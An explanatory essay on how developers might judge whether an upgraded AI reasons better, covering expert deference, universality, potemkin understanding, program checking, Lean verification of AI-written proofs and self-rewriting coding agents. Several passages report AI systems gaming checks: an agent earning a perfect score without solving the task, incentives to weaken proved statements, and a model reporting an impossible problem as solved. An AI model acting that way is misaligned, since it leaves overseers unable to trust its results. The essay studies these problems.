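An old assistant prefers its own forecast to a different one that it already knows, but it may have good reason to hand over a decision before it knows its successor's forecast. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues work out when it should hand over the decision in *Deference Done Better* (2021). In their account, deferring to an expert means preferring that any decision be made with the expert's probabilities and one's own utilities. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney.

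The traditional condition, called Reflection, is that you adopt the expert's probabilities as your own when you learn them. It fails when the expert is unsure whether those are the right probabilities to hold. Suppose the old assistant gives 0.5 to each of two worlds, a and b. It knows that its successor will give 0.9 to a if a is real, and 0.8 to b if b is real. If it learns that the successor's probability for a is 0.9, it can infer that a is certain, so it shouldn't adopt 0.9. But the successor's probabilities are closer to the truth than its own in both worlds, so the old assistant would gladly let the successor decide.

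Dorst and colleagues replace Reflection with a condition they call total trust. For every quantity X and every number t,

E_old[ X | E_new[X] ≥ t ] ≥ t.

Here E_old and E_new are the two systems' estimates. Total trust requires that if the old system learns that the new one's estimate of X is at least t, its own estimate becomes at least t. Total trust provably holds exactly when the old system would hand over every decision. To see why handing over every decision requires this condition, suppose it fails for some X and t, and the new system must choose between X and a fixed sum slightly below t. The new system will choose X whenever its estimate is at least t, but in those cases the old system expects X to be worth less than the fixed sum.

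The condition has to cover all quantities, because trust about yes-or-no questions is not enough. In this example from the paper, the old system trusts the new one's probability for every statement, even conditional on other statements:

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Expected value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of the bet | 29 | −3 | −13 | |
| Old system's probabilities | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
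| New system's, if world 1 is real | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| New system's, if world 2 is real | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| New system's, if world 3 is real | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The new system would take the bet in every world, and the old system expects to lose by it.

Total trust allows for some miscalibration. Suppose the old assistant expects its successor to be certain, and right, about half of all trains, with equal numbers late and punctual. For the other trains, it expects the successor to give a 60% chance of lateness, when only half of them will be late. A bet on each train wins 45 if the train is late and loses 55 if it isn't. The old assistant, which puts the chance of lateness at 50%, would decline. The successor would accept for three trains in four and win two of those three bets, for an average gain of 8.75 per train. It would be wrong to accept the bets where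 it gives a 60% chance, but the old assistant should still let it decide.

Dorst and colleagues state exactly what the old system must already believe for total trust to hold. First, its probabilities must be a weighted average of those it thinks the new system might have. Suppose the old system gives world a a probability of 0.95 and knows that the successor will never go above 0.9. It cannot totally trust the successor, because the successor would decline bets on a that are worth taking only above 92%, and the old system expects to profit from those bets. It would refuse to defer even if its own 0.95 were badly overconfident.

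The other requirement is that each set of probabilities the successor might have must be an average of two things: what the successor would believe if told that this set was the right one to have, and the other sets it thinks might be right instead. With two worlds, a and b, the successor's probability for a must therefore be at least as high when a is real as when b is. This rules out a successor that gives 0.2 to whichever world is real.

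Total trust is also equivalent to the old system expecting the new one's estimates to be at least as accurate as its own under every suitable scoring rule. Expecting this under a single rule isn't enough. In another of the paper's examples, the old system expects the new one to have a better Brier score on every statement. But on learning that the new system gives a certain statement 0.9, the old system would believe it only to degree 0.8, so it would expect to lose by letting the new system take bets on that statement that are worth taking only if its probability is at least 85%.

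A computer can check these conditions quickly when the list of worlds is short. For a language model, someone would first have to supply the probability of each possible answer in each state of the world. Test results could help estimate these probabilities, but if the estimates are wrong, the old system may totally trust a successor that reasons worse than it does. The theory is most complete for deference on every question at once. Trust can also be limited to a topic, as when people trust a weather forecaster only about the weather. For that case, Dorst and colleagues left open whether total trust is enough to justify handing over decisions.

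### Universality and epistemic dominance

A system can be completely trustworthy and still miss something that another system has worked out. This matters when people, with help from AI, have to judge the work of a more capable system. In *Towards formalizing universality*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to define what it would mean for a question-answering system A to know everything that another computation C knows.

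Requiring A to be more accurate than C on every question would be hopeless, because even true evidence makes some beliefs less accurate. Christiano therefore defines "better informed" from the viewpoint of an observer with expectations E. The expectations E_A dominate E_C if, for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ of the two sets of expectations,

E[ X | Φ(E_A, E_C) ] = E[ E_A[X] | Φ(E_A, E_C) ].

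For example, if the observer learns that A expects a delay of about 5 minutes and C expects about 20, the observer should expect about 5, since in its view C's opinion adds nothing to A's.

To apply this, we need to know what A and C believe. We can ask A. C might be a chess program that doesn't answer questions, but we could assume it is trying to win and infer from its move that it expects a certain line to succeed. A "epistemically dominates" C if A's stated beliefs dominate the beliefs that any reasonable procedure of this kind would ascribe to C. No fixed system could do this for every C, so Christiano lets A have more resources when C is more complex. A family of systems A[C] is universal if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every C. He hopes A[C] needs to be only slightly more powerful than C.

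Christiano describes the definition as preliminary, and its largest gap is the word "reasonable". The procedure for ascribing beliefs isn't supposed to do the hard work itself, but it is unclear how much it may do. For example, if C simulates a room atom by atom, and two people are in the room, it is unclear whether C has beliefs about them.

"Nice" is also vague, meaning roughly that a property is simple to define and still holds after very small changes in the numbers. This vagueness matters for the successor that gives 0.9 to world a or 0.8 to world b. "The successor gives more than 0.5 to a" seems to be a nice property, but an observer who learns it can be certain of a, while the successor gives a only 0.9. The equation therefore fails for a successor that the old assistant would gladly let decide. Christiano acknowledges that the definition is tricky when X is related to the behaviour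 of the systems being compared, as it is here.

Finally, the result depends on the observer. A universal system must know every fact the observer knows, so a system could be universal for its developers but not for its users. An observer may also trust a program that calculated its answers but not one that gives exactly the same answers because it contains a lucky guess. Testing the answers alone therefore cannot establish dominance.

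In principle, a developer could define "understands more" as epistemic dominance, with the new version as A and the old version as C. But nobody could yet verify that the new version meets this definition. Christiano proposes candidates for universality, such as a debate between perfect debaters with a human judge, but doesn't prove that any of them qualifies. He considers none of the practical versions plausible without additional mechanisms. The most concrete progress is a set of informal sketches. For example, if C makes predictions by deduction from axioms that fit its training data, a system that can see the data could confirm that the axioms fit and then follow the same deductions.

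### Potemkin understanding

An agent can know that something is true without understanding why. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) develops a logic with a formula for "i understands why φ better than j". Each explanation has a grade. An agent understands φ at level n if a single explanation of grade n or higher works in every situation the agent considers possible. Agent i understands φ better than j if j at least knows φ and i reaches a higher level. The definition is consistent, and for any fixed number of levels a program can decide which formulas are valid. But the logic doesn't determine what makes one explanation better than another, so its user has to supply the grades.

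Teachers usually settle for exams. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, set out the assumption that exams depend on. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks each relevant text as a valid use of the concept (1) or not (0). The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions S is a keystone if it is a smallest set for which

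for all f in F_h: if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*.

Suppose people have only three ideas of what a haiku is: three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, which is correct; three lines of 5, 8 and 5; or any three lines. Then "Is this 5-8-5 poem a haiku?" is a keystone question, because only people with the correct idea will say no. A language model could also say no, yet reject every genuine haiku about trains. It would have potemkin understanding, which means answering every keystone question correctly while having an interpretation other than the correct one, f*.

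Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using the request for a definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table gives their error rates on other tasks about concepts they had defined correctly. (The paper doubles the first row, so that guessing scores 1.)

| Task | Average error | Best model | Worst model |
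|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether an example fits the concept | 28% | 24% | 33% |
| Write an example that meets given constraints | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or doesn't fit | 40% | 29% | 52% |

GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that didn't follow it, and then recognised that the verse didn't rhyme.

The researchers also had models write an example of a concept and then asked them, in a separate query, whether the example fit the concept. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases, ranging from 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. In another test, models wrote and answered new questions on a topic and then graded the answers. The grades were wrong or inconsistent with the answers in about 31% of cases, and o3-mini did no better than average. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* observes that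 reasoning models were more coherent by the first measure but not clearly better by the second.

Another objection in the same critique is that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. The researchers did not test people for comparison. They argue that people who understood the concepts would not make the errors they found, and they report that adding correctly judged examples to the keystone improved later performance only modestly. This is decent evidence that a definition was a poor test for these models, but not that their errors were unlike any a person would make.

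In this theory, a keystone works only for a known set of possible misunderstandings. Even if a developer found good keystones for the old model, retraining could introduce new misunderstandings that those questions might not detect.

The models in the study are now well out of date, and related tests show large gains. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) used pairs of engineering problems, one sound and one with a flaw that makes it impossible. Claude Opus 5 recognised the flaw in 15 of 30 problems where Opus 4.8 had missed it, and the reverse never happened. But the paper also found that a model can notice that a problem is impossible and still report it as solved. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found something similar with definitions missing an essential part. In 78 cases, two reasoning models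 both accepted a faulty definition that at least one simpler model rejected. Sometimes the reasoning model had spotted the problem and dismissed it.

### Is understanding more than performance?

All these tests measure performance, and some researchers hold that there is nothing else to measure. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) defines understanding functionally, so that a model understands a task if it performs at least as well as a human expert. This definition is easy to apply, but it cannot rank two systems that both outperform the experts. Every strong chess program of the past two decades understands chess by this definition, including programs that lose badly to their successors. A developer could drop the human standard and say that the better player understands more, but "understands more" would then mean only "scores higher".

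The opposing view is that understanding depends on how a system arrives at its answers. *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (2022) argues that behavioural tests are necessary but may not be sufficient. We can usually trust them with people because we assume other people's minds represent things much as ours do, but we can't assume this about models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes three levels of understanding to look for inside a model. At the lowest level, the model has internal features that connect different appearances of the same thing. At the next, it keeps track of facts as they change. At the highest, it replaces memorised facts with a compact mechanism that generates them.

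For upgrades, the two views differ less than they seem to. Suppose one model has memorised all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and another has learned to carry. Both get a perfect score on those sums, but only the second has a method that extends to three-digit numbers, so the difference in mechanism affects performance when the questions change. If two models gave the same answers to every possible question using the same resources, a developer would have no practical reason to prefer one, whatever philosophers concluded about their understanding. Looking inside a model is useful because no test covers every question. Gross and colleagues, for example, used a network's mechanism to write compact proofs that guarantee its average accuracy without running every input.

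Another proposal, from *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), is that a machine has gained scientific understanding if it can transfer that understanding to a human expert. Such a transfer would be persuasive evidence, and it doesn't require anyone to interpret the machine's internals. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. An upgraded system might understand something that no expert could learn, such as a proof too long for anyone to follow, and the test would miss that improvement.

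## Checking each answer instead of the reasoner

A developer who can't specify what better reasoning is may still be able to check the answers a system produces. For example, a computer can check a proof that is too long for any expert to follow, and the developer doesn't need to know how the system found the proof or what it would mean for the system to understand it. This approach works wherever a machine can tell right answers from wrong ones, which is often much easier than finding the right ones.

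### A random test for matrix multiplication

Multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications by the usual method. Suppose an untrusted program returns C as the product of A and B. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check C without repeating the work:

1. Choose a column r of n numbers, each 0 or 1 according to a coin flip.
2. Multiply B by r and then A by the result, which gives A(Br). Also calculate Cr.
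3. Reject C if the two results differ.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes n² multiplications, so each trial takes about 3n². For n = 1,000, that is three million, compared with a billion for the full product.

A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has at least one entry that isn't zero. Call it d, in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then

d · rⱼ + (terms that don't involve rⱼ).

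Whatever the other coin flips are, switching rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes this entry by d, so it is zero for at most one of the two values. One trial therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/2. Twenty independent trials all miss it with probability at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. Together they take about 6% of the work of the full multiplication.

The argument makes no assumption about the program that produced C. Computer scientists build the same feature into the definition of an interactive proof, which *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) sets out. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a fast verifier that a claim is true. Completeness means that the verifier almost always accepts a true claim from a correct prover. Soundness means that

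for every prover P* and every false claim x: the verifier almost always rejects x.

Soundness covers every possible prover, so it covers the next version of a reasoner as well as the current one. The developer can replace the reasoner a thousand times without a new proof. The risk of accepting a wrong answer grows with the number of answers, not the number of upgrades. Out of a million wrong products, about one might pass 20 trials. With 60 trials, each wrong product would have less than a one in 10¹⁸ chance of passing.

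The coin flips must stay secret until C is fixed. If a system had advance access to them and r₃ was 0, it could put any numbers in the third column of C and still pass.

### Program checking

Some answers come with a certificate, extra output that makes them easy to check. For example, the prime factors of a large number are hard to find but easy to multiply together. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares a certificate to a proof in a book, which the reader can check without asking the author anything.

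Other answers have no known short certificate, and the checker has to ask questions. In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of program checking that allows this. A checker for a function f takes a program P and an input x, and may also run P on other inputs. With high probability, it must do two things:

- If P is correct on every input, accept P(x).
- If P(x) ≠ f(x), report a fault.

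They also required the checker's own work to take less time than computing f, so that the checker couldn't simply recompute f with a second program that might contain the same mistake.

One of their examples, graph isomorphism, is like deciding whether two railway maps show the same network under different station names. If P answers yes, the checker can ask further questions to get a list of matching stations, then use it to compare the maps. If P answers no, the checker has no such list to test, so it flips a coin to pick one of the two maps, shuffles its station names at random and asks P whether the result matches the first map. P should answer yes if the shuffled map came from the first and no if it came from the second. But if the two maps show the same network, the shuffled copies look alike and P can only guess. P would then have less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly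 twenty times in a row.

Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. These problems include many questions about whether a player can force a win in a board game, where writing out the winning strategy could take exponentially many pages. The difficulty is often the prover's workload. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) points out that even some efficient general protocols may take the prover longer than the original calculation. Researchers are still extending the method to practical tools. For example, *iSMC* (2026) adds interactive certification to a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach.

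### Models that prove their own answers

A neural network can learn to produce certificates as well as answers. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained small transformers to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Along with its answer g for the numbers a and b, the model gives two whole numbers u and v. The verifier checks that

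g divides a, g divides b, and u · a + v · b = g.

If g = u · a + v · b for integers u and v, any common divisor of a and b also divides g, so it can't be larger than g. For 252 and 198, a model can prove that the greatest common divisor is 18 by giving u = 4 and v = −5, since 18 divides both numbers and 1,008 − 990 = 18. It can't prove the answer 9 this way, although 9 also divides both numbers, because 252u + 198v is always a multiple of 18.

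An ordinary transformer trained to give only the divisor was right 99.8% of the time, but its output didn't show which answers were wrong. The researchers trained other copies to imitate accepted proofs, and these proved about 60% of their answers. Further training on the verifier's feedback raised this to 78%. The best model, trained on examples that also showed the intermediate steps of the calculation, proved 96%.

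These percentages measure how often a model succeeds. The verifier protects against wrong answers equally well for all the models, including an untrained one. A bad upgrade could leave the assistant unable to prove anything, but it could not make the verifier accept a false answer. Developers have since trained AI systems for mathematics in a similar way, with a proof checker in place of the small verifier.

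### The Unique Games Conjecture

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 families of mathematical problems. According to *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average computation per result was equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

One example of a unique game is to paint every station on a rail map in one of k colours. Each link has a rule under which the colour of either end determines the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by trying each colour for one station and following the links. The unique games conjecture concerns maps where even the best colouring breaks a few rules.

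*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) gives the exact theorem. For any fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, a fast procedure turns every 3SAT problem (a standard hard problem about satisfying a list of logical conditions) into a unique game with a fixed number of colours. If the 3SAT problem has a solution, some colouring satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the rules, and if it has none, no colouring satisfies more than a share δ. A fast way to tell these two kinds of game apart would therefore give a fast way to solve 3SAT and every other problem in the class NP.

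OpenAI also published the proof in the language of the proof assistant Lean. Most of the papers in the release had no such formal version, as Xie (2026) notes in *What the Machine Invented*. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that hardly anyone had understood any of the new proofs the day after the release. His wife Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". The Lean version allowed mathematicians to rely on the result before they could explain it.

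### What a proof checker trusts

Lean accepts a proof only if a small program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from the axioms and definitions. Even if an unreliable AI wrote the proof, the user only has to trust the axioms, the kernel, the computer that runs it and the statement of the theorem.

The checks on a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced in November 2026, show how much of this a third party can confirm. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 of its modules without errors. The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which let a proof treat equivalent statements as equal, pick an element from any non-empty collection, and treat related objects as a single object. Two independently written kernels also accepted the whole proof, so an error in Lean's own kernel would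 not be enough to let a false theorem through. This precaution is reasonable because Lean has had at least one bug that affected its soundness.

Such checks can require a lot of hardware. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), compiling it took a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

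The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as if they came from someone deliberately trying to cheat. It recommends checking them with a tool called comparator, which confirms that the finished proof proves the user's original statement and not an easier one.

### Counting theorems

Proof checking gives one kind of upgrade a formal definition. For a fixed list of statements S₁, …, S_N and a time limit T, let

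score(p) = the number of statements Sᵢ for which p produces a proof that the checker accepts within time T.

The new version q proves more theorems than p if score(q) > score(p), and a computer can check this by running both. Lean has a public leaderboard based on this idea, with reviewed problems and automatically checked solutions.

This doesn't define "understands more mathematics". Someone still has to choose the list, because a count of theorems is easy to inflate. A pocket calculator could produce a million theorems like 1 + 2 = 3. Even on a well-chosen list, the score ignores much of what mathematicians want from a proof. Moshkovitz complained that the paper on unique games cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied despite known impossibility results. A paper that gave the explanation would earn the same score if its formal proof were the same.

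Xie also tried to judge how new the ideas were in 38 of the 372 families. The possible grades were "new", "new combination", "incremental" and "unclear", but some results needed labels in between, such as "combination bordering new". Xie calls these judgements provisional, and running a checker cannot settle them.

### When the formal statement is wrong

As with software, a valid proof can be a proof of the wrong statement. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

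for all natural numbers a, b, c and n: if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and nobody will prove this version. Mistakes are harder to notice when they make a statement easier to prove. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, a 2026 benchmark that tested programs that translate mathematics into Lean. One program received the deliberately wrong claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The program translated the claim with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so no x can contradict the translated statement, and the false claim becomes provable.

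Also requiring a proof that the conditions can be satisfied would catch this error, but it would miss a satisfiable statement that is too weak. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

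How much a person has to read depends on the available definitions. The final statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Anthropic's proof takes only a few lines, which correctly require a, b and c to be positive. Asher (2026) quotes them in full in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library. In November 2026, Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have checked all of those lines carefully, and considered the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement was right. That is fairly good evidence here, because a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false.

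Research on new topics often needs new definitions. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) found no established Lean library for its field, so its formal version includes its own definitions. The paper describes these definitions as a potential source of error.

A formal proof can also differ from the written argument it supposedly translates. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no program can solve. Their result is a good reason not to treat a Lean proof as confirmation of every step in a paper. It matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, because any valid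 formal proof is enough if the final statement correctly expresses the theorem. Asher found many differences between Anthropic's intermediate results and the papers they came from, but none of those he investigated established a mathematical error.

### How often AI gets specifications wrong

AI systems are much better at writing specifications that pass mechanical checks than at writing ones that say the right thing. Tolmach and Klaus collect several measurements from 2026:

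| What the AI wrote | Passed mechanical checks | Matched what it described |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean | 89.5% | 60.5% |
| Models of real software systems in TLA+, a specification language | nearly 100% | about 46% |

If all the faithful Lean statements compiled, about a third of the statements that compiled were wrong. In one of the software tests, researchers asked Claude for a specification of how the program Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping several computers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd.

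Asking another AI to review the specification helps only somewhat. In a study of specifications for Verus, a verification tool for Rust, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones. FaithformBench found that silent corrections, like the one that turned x into a natural number, were worst in the translators that handled correct statements best. A system that tends to produce sensible mathematics may repair an error it should have preserved.

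These findings support the view of Tolmach and Klaus that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to the specification. An AI system rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it must prove, so the same system should not control both the statement and the proof. Keles (2026) adds in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that AI has perhaps multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, which leaves far more definitions and models for people to review.

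Still, the difficulty often shrinks a lot when it moves. A mathematician can read the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute, without needing to read the 13 million lines of proof. The statement is this short because other people have already defined whole numbers, addition and powers. There is more to check for the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, where one proposed Lean statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. For most software, a specification is faithful only if it matches what people want the program to do in the outside world. Fedorin (2026) concludes in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that a better programming language can't easily solve this part of the problem.

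### Finding more answers or accepting more tasks

A new system may score higher on checked tasks because it finds acceptable answers more often, or because the developer has changed the rules so that acceptable answers are possible for more tasks. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) separates these causes with an experiment on repairing small programs.

Each program has eight inputs, each 0 or 1. Seven gates arranged like a knockout tournament combine them into a single output, and each gate is an AND, an OR or an XOR. Every gate starts as an AND. A search procedure changes gates until the program produces the required output for all 256 combinations of inputs. It may change only the four first-round gates under the narrow rules, but all seven gates under the wide rules.

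| Gates it may change | Tasks with an acceptable answer | Average checks, blind search | Average checks, search with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 81 | 41 | 5.56 |
| All seven | 2,187 | 1,094 | 10.42 |

The blind search tries candidates in a fixed order. The other search learns from each failed check which inputs gave the wrong output, and skips candidates that would fail on the same inputs. It needs about a hundredth as many checks under the wide rules, but both searches can eventually solve the same 2,187 tasks. (The saving in total computation is smaller, because skipping candidates also takes work.)

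Some of these tasks have no solution under the narrow rules, so no search can solve them. Suppose the output should be 1 whenever the first four inputs are all 1 or the last four are all 1. When the first four are 1 and the others are 0, the second half of the tournament produces 0 whichever gates it contains, because AND, OR and XOR all turn two zeros into 0. The final gate is still an AND, so the output is 0 when it should be 1.

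An AI that gets better at mathematics is usually getting better at finding answers that the checker accepts. Whether a statement has a Lean proof depends on the axioms, not on whether anyone can find one, so a developer can measure this kind of improvement without changing the checker.

Widening the range of tasks the checker accepts requires new evidence that the checker is still sound. Adding an inconsistent axiom to Lean, for example, would make every statement provable. Any competent prover would soon reach the maximum score, and a gate based only on the score would approve the change.

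Lu also shows when repetition can make an unreliable checker reliable. Suppose each run of the checker accepts a right answer with probability at least 2/3 and a wrong one with probability at most 1/3. A majority vote over N independent runs then errs with probability at most e^(−N/18), so 249 runs are enough for less than one error in a million. But an AI judge may not meet these conditions. If it accepts any travel plan that comes with a confident explanation, it will make the same mistake in all 249 runs, so their agreement doesn't establish that the verdict is correct.

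### Questions without certificates

The assistant that plans journeys can sometimes prove that a plan is the best possible. Suppose that it proposes a three-hour route and that the time for each connection is fixed. As a certificate, it can give every station s a number m(s), with 0 for the starting point and 180 for the destination, such that

for every connection from s to t: m(t) ≤ m(s) + (minutes from s to t).

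Adding up these inequalities along any route shows that the route takes at least 180 minutes. A simple program can check the numbers without searching for routes. But if the family would prefer a slower train with a sea view, the certificate proves the wrong thing, and no one has a formula for the plan they would like best. Keles similarly points out that engineers can precisely define properties of a car's engine, but there is no mathematical formula for a good seat.

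The choice of which problem to work on is even harder to check, because a solution can prove that the problem was solvable but not that it was worth solving. Much of the value of the work on Fermat's Last Theorem came from methods that mathematicians developed along the way and then used elsewhere. Nobody could have put those methods in a certificate when the work began. Even afterwards, a certificate would have to compare the result with what the same people could have achieved on problems they never attempted.

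People often choose the questions themselves. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean version, while the human author chose the questions and checked the main definitions. Lean could confirm that the agents had proved their theorems, but it could not check the author's choice of questions.

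## Test scores used in place of a specification

A travel plan doesn't come with a proof that it is good, so developers usually compare two versions of a planner by running both on a set of tasks and keeping the one with the higher score. They can test any upgrade this way, including one that changes every weight, as long as someone can mark the answers. The tasks and the marking scheme then take the place of a specification, although nobody has shown that they match what people mean by better planning.

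### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, had a coding agent rewrite itself under a gate of this kind. The agent is a program that gives a language model tools for reading, editing and running code. The model's weights stay fixed, and only the program around it changes. Each round has four steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores and few children improve an agent's odds, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
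2. Show the parent the logs of its own test results. It proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. Test the child on ten coding tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. If it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks in the archive's top two, test it on another 140.
4. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

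After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, which uses problems from real Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features included a tool that edits part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and a procedure that makes several attempts and asks a model to pick the best. The gains carried over to another language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the final one solved 59.5%.

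The fourth step is unusual for a gate because it can accept an agent that scores lower than its parent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent did, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have ended that lineage before it produced the best agent.

The score that guides a search tends to overstate the winning agent's ability. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the best agent reached 38.0%, compared with 30.7% on the full benchmark. A search that keeps the best of 80 noisy results will often pick an agent that was lucky on those tasks. Even on 200 tasks, an agent that solves half of such problems on average could easily score anywhere from 43% to 57%. In another experiment with a different objective, one agent earned a perfect score without solving the problem the score was supposed to measure.

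### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin machine favours high-scoring parents on the assumption that an agent better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself. This is plausible because both jobs involve editing code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the assumption limiting because it is unlikely to hold for other skills. An agent that learns to write better poetry, for example, doesn't necessarily get better at modifying its own program.

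Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that the assumption is weak even for coding. They took the family trees from finished searches and recorded the best score that any descendant of each agent reached. They then measured how well different ratings of an agent correlated with that figure. The Darwin machine and a similar system called SICA rate an agent by its own score. The Huxley machine pools the results of the agent and all its descendants:

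rating = (tests passed by the agent and its descendants) / (tests taken by them).

Suppose agent X scores 50% and its two children score 40% each, while agent Y scores 35% and its children score 45% and 55%. If all six took the same number of tests, X's rating is about 43% and Y's is 45%. The Huxley machine would therefore tend to choose Y as the next parent.

| Rating | Correlation on 60 SWE-bench tasks | Correlation on Polyglot |
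|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Own score (Darwin) | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Pooled results (Huxley) | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The researchers left the branch containing the best descendant out of the pooled results to avoid circularity. By these figures, an agent's own score accounts for 8% to 20% of the variation in how good its descendants became. The table gives more weight to agents that took more tests. If every agent counts equally, the Huxley rating's correlation on SWE-bench falls to 0.51, compared with 0.41 for Darwin and 0.44 for SICA, so its advantage there is less certain.

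It is also unclear how much the better rating improves the final agent. With up to 800 test runs per search, the Huxley machine's best agent solved 34 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin machine's solved 32. SICA's solved 30, but repeated errors stalled its search after 360 runs. The Huxley machine used less than half as much computing time as the Darwin machine, but its lead of two tasks could easily be chance. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) ran a simplified version of the Huxley rule twelve times in each of four settings. On new tasks, its final agents scored on average 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points higher than those from a search guided by the parent's score. But the Huxley searches also tried at least six times as many children, because the other method had spent most of its test runs on calibration.

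The Huxley machine still measures potential by benchmark scores, though it uses the scores of later generations. These scores become less useful as agents approach the maximum. Darzi and colleagues cite a successor, the Mendel Gödel machine, that has reached 93.3% on Polyglot with a newer language model, which leaves little room to detect further improvement.

### Evaluators that change with the agents

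Some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no automatic test. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues use AI evaluators that improve along with the agents they mark. The search is divided into epochs, and a single frozen evaluator marks all the work within each one. Meanwhile, the search modifies copies of the evaluator and tests them on a fixed set of cases with known verdicts, such as real decisions to accept or reject papers. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator that does best on this set takes over. The system then deletes every result that depended on the old evaluator, because marks from two evaluators aren't comparable. According to the University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), the search chooses parents by the Huxley rule, so it can reward edits that don't raise scores immediately.

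The fixed set limits how far the evaluators can drift. If each evaluator's measured accuracy on the set is within η of its true accuracy there, a replacement can be at most 2η less accurate on the set than the evaluator it replaces.

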